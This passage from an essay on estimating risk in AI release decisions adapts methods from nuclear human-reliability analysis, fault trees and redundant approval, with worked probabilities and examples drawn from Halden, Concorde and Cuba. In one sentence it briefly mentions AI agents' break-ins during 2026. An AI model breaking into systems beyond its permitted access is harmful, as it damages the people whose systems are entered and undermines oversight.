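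Anthropic's share price does not settle the question either. The shares rose about 7% when trading opened on 30 November and closed almost 16% higher, but a major index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The rise might also mean that investors saw little harm in the delay, or that they thought it would protect the company from something worse.

Outsiders also know little about who decided. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about risk and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. It has not made clear whether the group was divided over GPT-6.1 Astra or whether managers overruled anyone. As with the *Challenger* launch, the announcement could be the same whether the judgment was unanimous or had been reversed under pressure.

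### Too few decisions and no catastrophe

Even if every stated reason were true, five decisions would provide little evidence. Suppose one model predicts that companies choose caution 90% of the time and another predicts 60%. Five cautious choices would favour the first model by about 7.6 to 1 if they were independent. But four of the five came from two companies in a single year, under much the same public pressure. If the five counted as only two independent choices, the ratio would fall to 2.25 to 1.

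Case selection matters more. Delays get more attention as safety decisions than ordinary releases do, but leaving out the ordinary releases would be like studying O-ring damage using only the flights that had it. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If an analyst added these to the five cases as choices against caution, the evidence would favour the second model by about 8 to 1.

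An analyst could reasonably argue that releasing a safe model is not reckless, so deciding which releases were cautious requires a view of the danger, and informed people disagree about it. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that this would require many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. A six-week delay may be a serious precaution if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, Anthropic is still taking an enormous risk and has delayed part of it until January.

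None of these decisions has led to a catastrophe, but that does not show who judged the danger correctly, because a record this short would probably look safe whichever view was right.

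## What can be modelled when a single decision cannot be predicted?

Reactor accidents are too rare to provide reliable statistics, so since the 1970s nuclear engineers have estimated how often operators would make the mistakes that could lead to one. Their methods produce an error rate but do not predict what a particular crew will do in a given situation. A plant's owner can use the rate to compare two designs or to find the step where operators most need help.

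### A base error rate and its multipliers

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make errors under given conditions. One widely used method, SPAR-H, starts with an error rate of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies the rate by a factor for each condition that raises or lowers it. In the original 1995 version, poor written procedures had a factor of 5, and so did high stress with adequate time. The estimated chance that a crew under both conditions would misdiagnose a fault was therefore 25% (1% × 5 × 5).

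Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced most of these numbers to an older handbook of error rates and some to judgment. The developers had no usable figures for poor teamwork, so they assumed it was as harmful as poor training or missing procedures and gave it a factor of 10. Applying that factor as well would raise the stressed crew's error rate to an impossible 250%, so an analyst would have to cap or adjust the result. Boring and Blackman acknowledged that the conditions may overlap and that their effects may not multiply.

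SPAR-H also differs from logit choice in that a serious threat raises the error rate, because it puts people under stress. In logit choice, people make fewer errors as the consequences of an error get worse. Danger could have both effects, reducing errors during months of preparation and increasing them once an alarm sounds.

### How well did analysts predict real crews?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported a direct test of such methods, described in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014). Fourteen crews of reactor operators worked through simulated accidents in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail. The analysts did not know how the crews had done, and the staff who recorded the crews' performance did not know the predictions.

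Small changes in conditions had large effects. All 14 crews found and isolated a ruptured steam generator when their instruments worked, but seven failed when the radiation readings that normally reveal the rupture were missing.

The analysts' estimates for a single task differed by a factor of up to about 100, even after the highest and lowest were excluded. Many were too low for the hardest tasks. One team predicted a 2.5% failure rate for a task that every crew failed, because it assumed that crews following the emergency procedures would understand what was happening. None of the methods gave consistently cautious estimates, so a regulator could not rely on any of them for a safe upper estimate.

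The experiment could provide little information about small probabilities. When all 14 crews succeeded, the plausible failure rates still ran from 0.01% to 13%, a range wide enough to include most predictions for an easy task.

A follow-up at an American plant separated the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that estimates from teams using the same method usually differed by a factor of about ten or less. They attribute much of that difference to analysts' decisions about how to apply the method. Most teams ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty, but many underestimated the hardest one, which all four crews failed. Studying the task in more detail did not always produce a better estimate.

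Analysts were therefore better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at estimating how often people would fail at them. The NRC has since published IDHEAS-ECA, a method that also covers decision-making and coordination between teams, which matter more than gauge reading when deciding whether to release a new AI system. But such a decision may lack the written procedure and known right answer that a control-room task usually has.

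An AI company could reuse the experiment's design more easily than its error rates. It could plant a serious flaw in a set of test results, give the results to several review panels and count how many approve the release. With 14 panels, it would detect a common mistake but could easily miss one that occurs once in 100 reviews.

### Estimating a disaster from its first steps

When nobody can simulate the whole disaster, analysts can divide it into steps and look for data on each. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the failures that could cause it. If several failures must all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, estimating each as if the earlier failures had already happened. If any of several routes would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

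The cryptographer Martin Hellman illustrates the approach with the supersonic airliner Concorde in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter in a Johns Hopkins volume on the risk of nuclear war. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst on debris and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. The first two steps, the burst tyre and the ruptured tank, had happened before. Concorde's tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures pierced a tank.

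Analysts could have estimated the remaining steps from fires on other aircraft. Suppose a tyre bursts on one flight in 2,000, a tenth of the bursts pierce a tank, a tenth of the leaks catch fire and a third of the fires cause a crash. The risk is then one in 600,000 per flight. But if the fractions for leaks that catch fire and fires that cause a crash are each three times too low, the risk is about one in 67,000.

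Hellman applies similar reasoning to nuclear deterrence and puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, meaning between a third of a percent and 3%. He considers 10% a likely upper limit because deterrence had lasted 66 years, and at 10% a year the chance of that would be only about one in 1,000.

His lower limit of 0.1% depends on how dangerous a crisis is. He counts one major crisis in those 66 years, over Cuba in 1962. At that rate there would be about 15 in a thousand years, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. But participants in the Cuban crisis disagreed widely about the danger. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100.

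At one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply an annual risk of nuclear war of 0.5% to 0.8%, assuming any war would have become nuclear. Bundy's odds imply about 0.015%, far below Hellman's lower limit. The frequency of such crises is also uncertain. With one crisis in 66 years, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from an average of one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

In *Reflections*, another chapter of the volume, Scouras argues that this kind of analysis is much less mature for people than for machines, because people adapt and nobody can list in advance everything they might do. He also warns that experts, even statisticians, tend to understate their own uncertainty. He recommends dividing the problem among specialists instead of asking one person to judge all of it, although no method of questioning experts can extract knowledge they do not have.

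Scouras also doubts calculations that assume the same risk every year. At a constant 1% a year, nuclear war eventually becomes almost certain. If the risk instead started at 1% and halved every 20 years, the total chance of war would never exceed about 25%.

A fault tree may also omit the path that leads to catastrophe. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) describes a test missile that the US Air Force launched from California during the Cuban Missile Crisis, while the base was fitting nuclear warheads to other missiles. Officials in Washington did not know about the launch, and Soviet observers could have mistaken it for an attack. The missile worked and the test was scheduled, so a list of possible malfunctions would not have included the launch.

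Scouras nevertheless defends very wide estimates. If experts conclude that the risk could be high or low, a government has no basis for assuming it is low. The same applies to the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, because analysts have no record like the one of aircraft fires from which to estimate the remaining steps to a disaster.

### Solving one model under several rules

A modeller who does not know how a firm makes decisions can solve the same model under several behavioural rules and report the range of results. Suppose a firm gains 10 units by releasing a system and nothing by waiting. There is a 0.1% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a disaster and the firm loses 5,000 units.

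The table shows the chance of a disaster under five rules, with no policy and with each of two policies. The first policy makes the firm pay ten times as much for a disaster. The second is an outside inspection that stops nine in ten dangerous systems, and the firm takes the inspection into account when it decides.

| How the firm decides | No policy | Ten times the liability | Outside inspection |
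|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest average payoff | 0.1% | 0 | 0.01% |
| Follows the 1992 prospect theory formulas | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Ignores any chance below 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Logit choice with a sensitivity of 0.1 | 0.06% | 0.002% | 0.007% |
| Intends to wait, but releases by mistake 1% of the time | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |

Greater liability does not reduce the highest figure, because a firm that ignores the chance of a disaster also ignores how much it would have to pay. The inspection reduces the highest figure from 0.1% to 0.01%. But it leads the firm that follows prospect theory to release a system it would otherwise have withheld, raising that firm's risk from zero to 0.01%.

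A policy conclusion passes this test if it holds under every rule compatible with the evidence. Here, the claim that inspection lowers the worst case passes, but the claim that it makes every firm safer does not. The claim that greater liability never increases the risk also passes, although it would be of little use to a regulator who suspected that firms were ignoring the danger.

The modeller should choose the rules before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be easy to find a reason to drop a rule that gave an awkward result. The range of results doesn't show which rule is most likely, and the real firm may follow one that nobody included. Changing the payoffs could also reverse some of the results, so the modeller has to vary the payoffs as well as the rules.

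### Making one error insufficient

An organisation can also arrange its decisions so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. In the earlier example, 200 decisions with a 1% chance of error each gave an 87% chance of at least one error. If a second person must approve each action and makes independent errors at the same rate, both will be wrong about the same decision only once in 10,000 times. The chance of at least one failure in 200 decisions then falls to about 2%.

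Suppose instead that a tenth of each person's errors are ones the other person makes too. These shared errors affect 0.1% of decisions, while separate errors coincide in only about 0.008%. The chance of at least one failure is then about 19%.

| Approvals required | Share of errors in common | Chance of at least one failure in 200 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 87% |
| Two | None | 2% |
| Two | A twentieth | 11% |
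| Two | A tenth | 19% |
| Two | Half | 63% |
| Three | A tenth, common to all three | 18% |

Adding a third reviewer who makes the same errors as the first two hardly helps. Halving the proportion of errors that the first two have in common helps much more.

Reviewers in one company have many reasons to make the same errors. They may read the same test results, report to the same executive and own shares that will rise if the launch succeeds. They may also have approved similar systems before and come to see the same warning signs as normal. Vaughan believed this had happened before the *Challenger* launch. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a release may check it less carefully, and the colleague may have been relying on the second check.

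Armed forces guard nuclear weapons with extensive training and shared responsibility, but Toton and Scouras warn that complacency can weaken both. They cite a 2007 flight in which a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear cruise missiles across the United States. Multiplying error rates can produce implausibly small numbers, so nuclear analysts often set a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors.

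Analysts can also overestimate how much one failure raises the chance of another. In one of the accidents simulated at Halden, seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry, but all seven started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. One team of analysts had predicted that 31% of such crews would fail again. At that rate, all seven would succeed only about 7% of the time. The NRC suggests that analysts paid too little attention to the new information that crews receive as an accident develops.

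A second approval is likely to help more if it brings new evidence. The second reviewer could run different tests, work for another organisation, and record a decision before seeing the first reviewer's. However, requiring two approvals also blocks more safe systems. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of safe systems by mistake, together they will block almost 10%. Requiring a second approval also offers no protection when the dangerous mistake is failing to act.

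### Which way a bias pushes, and when

Behavioural models can help with this kind of design by indicating the direction of a bias and the conditions that strengthen it, even if they cannot supply a reliable error rate. For example, short runs of safe outcomes tend to make people underestimate rare dangers, so a company can show reviewers the full record and describe near misses as near disasters.

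Sometimes even the direction of an effect depends on something outsiders cannot observe, such as whether a lagging firm's managers are focused on their target or on survival. A safety rule for such a firm should work in both cases.

Conditions that strengthen a bias can also make reviewers err together. Suppose nine in ten decisions are calm, with an error rate of 0.5% for each of two reviewers, and the rest are rushed, with an error rate of 5.5%. Each reviewer's average error rate is still 1%. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that both err on the same decision at least once in 200 decisions is about 6%. This is three times the figure for a constant error rate, because both reviewers are rushed at the same time.

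If the company could postpone every rushed decision until the reviewers had enough time, the chance would fall to about 0.5%. It would need to know only that haste makes errors more common, not which decision would go wrong. But some decisions cannot wait. A company that discovers attackers exploiting a flaw in its system may have to decide within hours whether to shut the system down, so it would need to rehearse that decision in advance.
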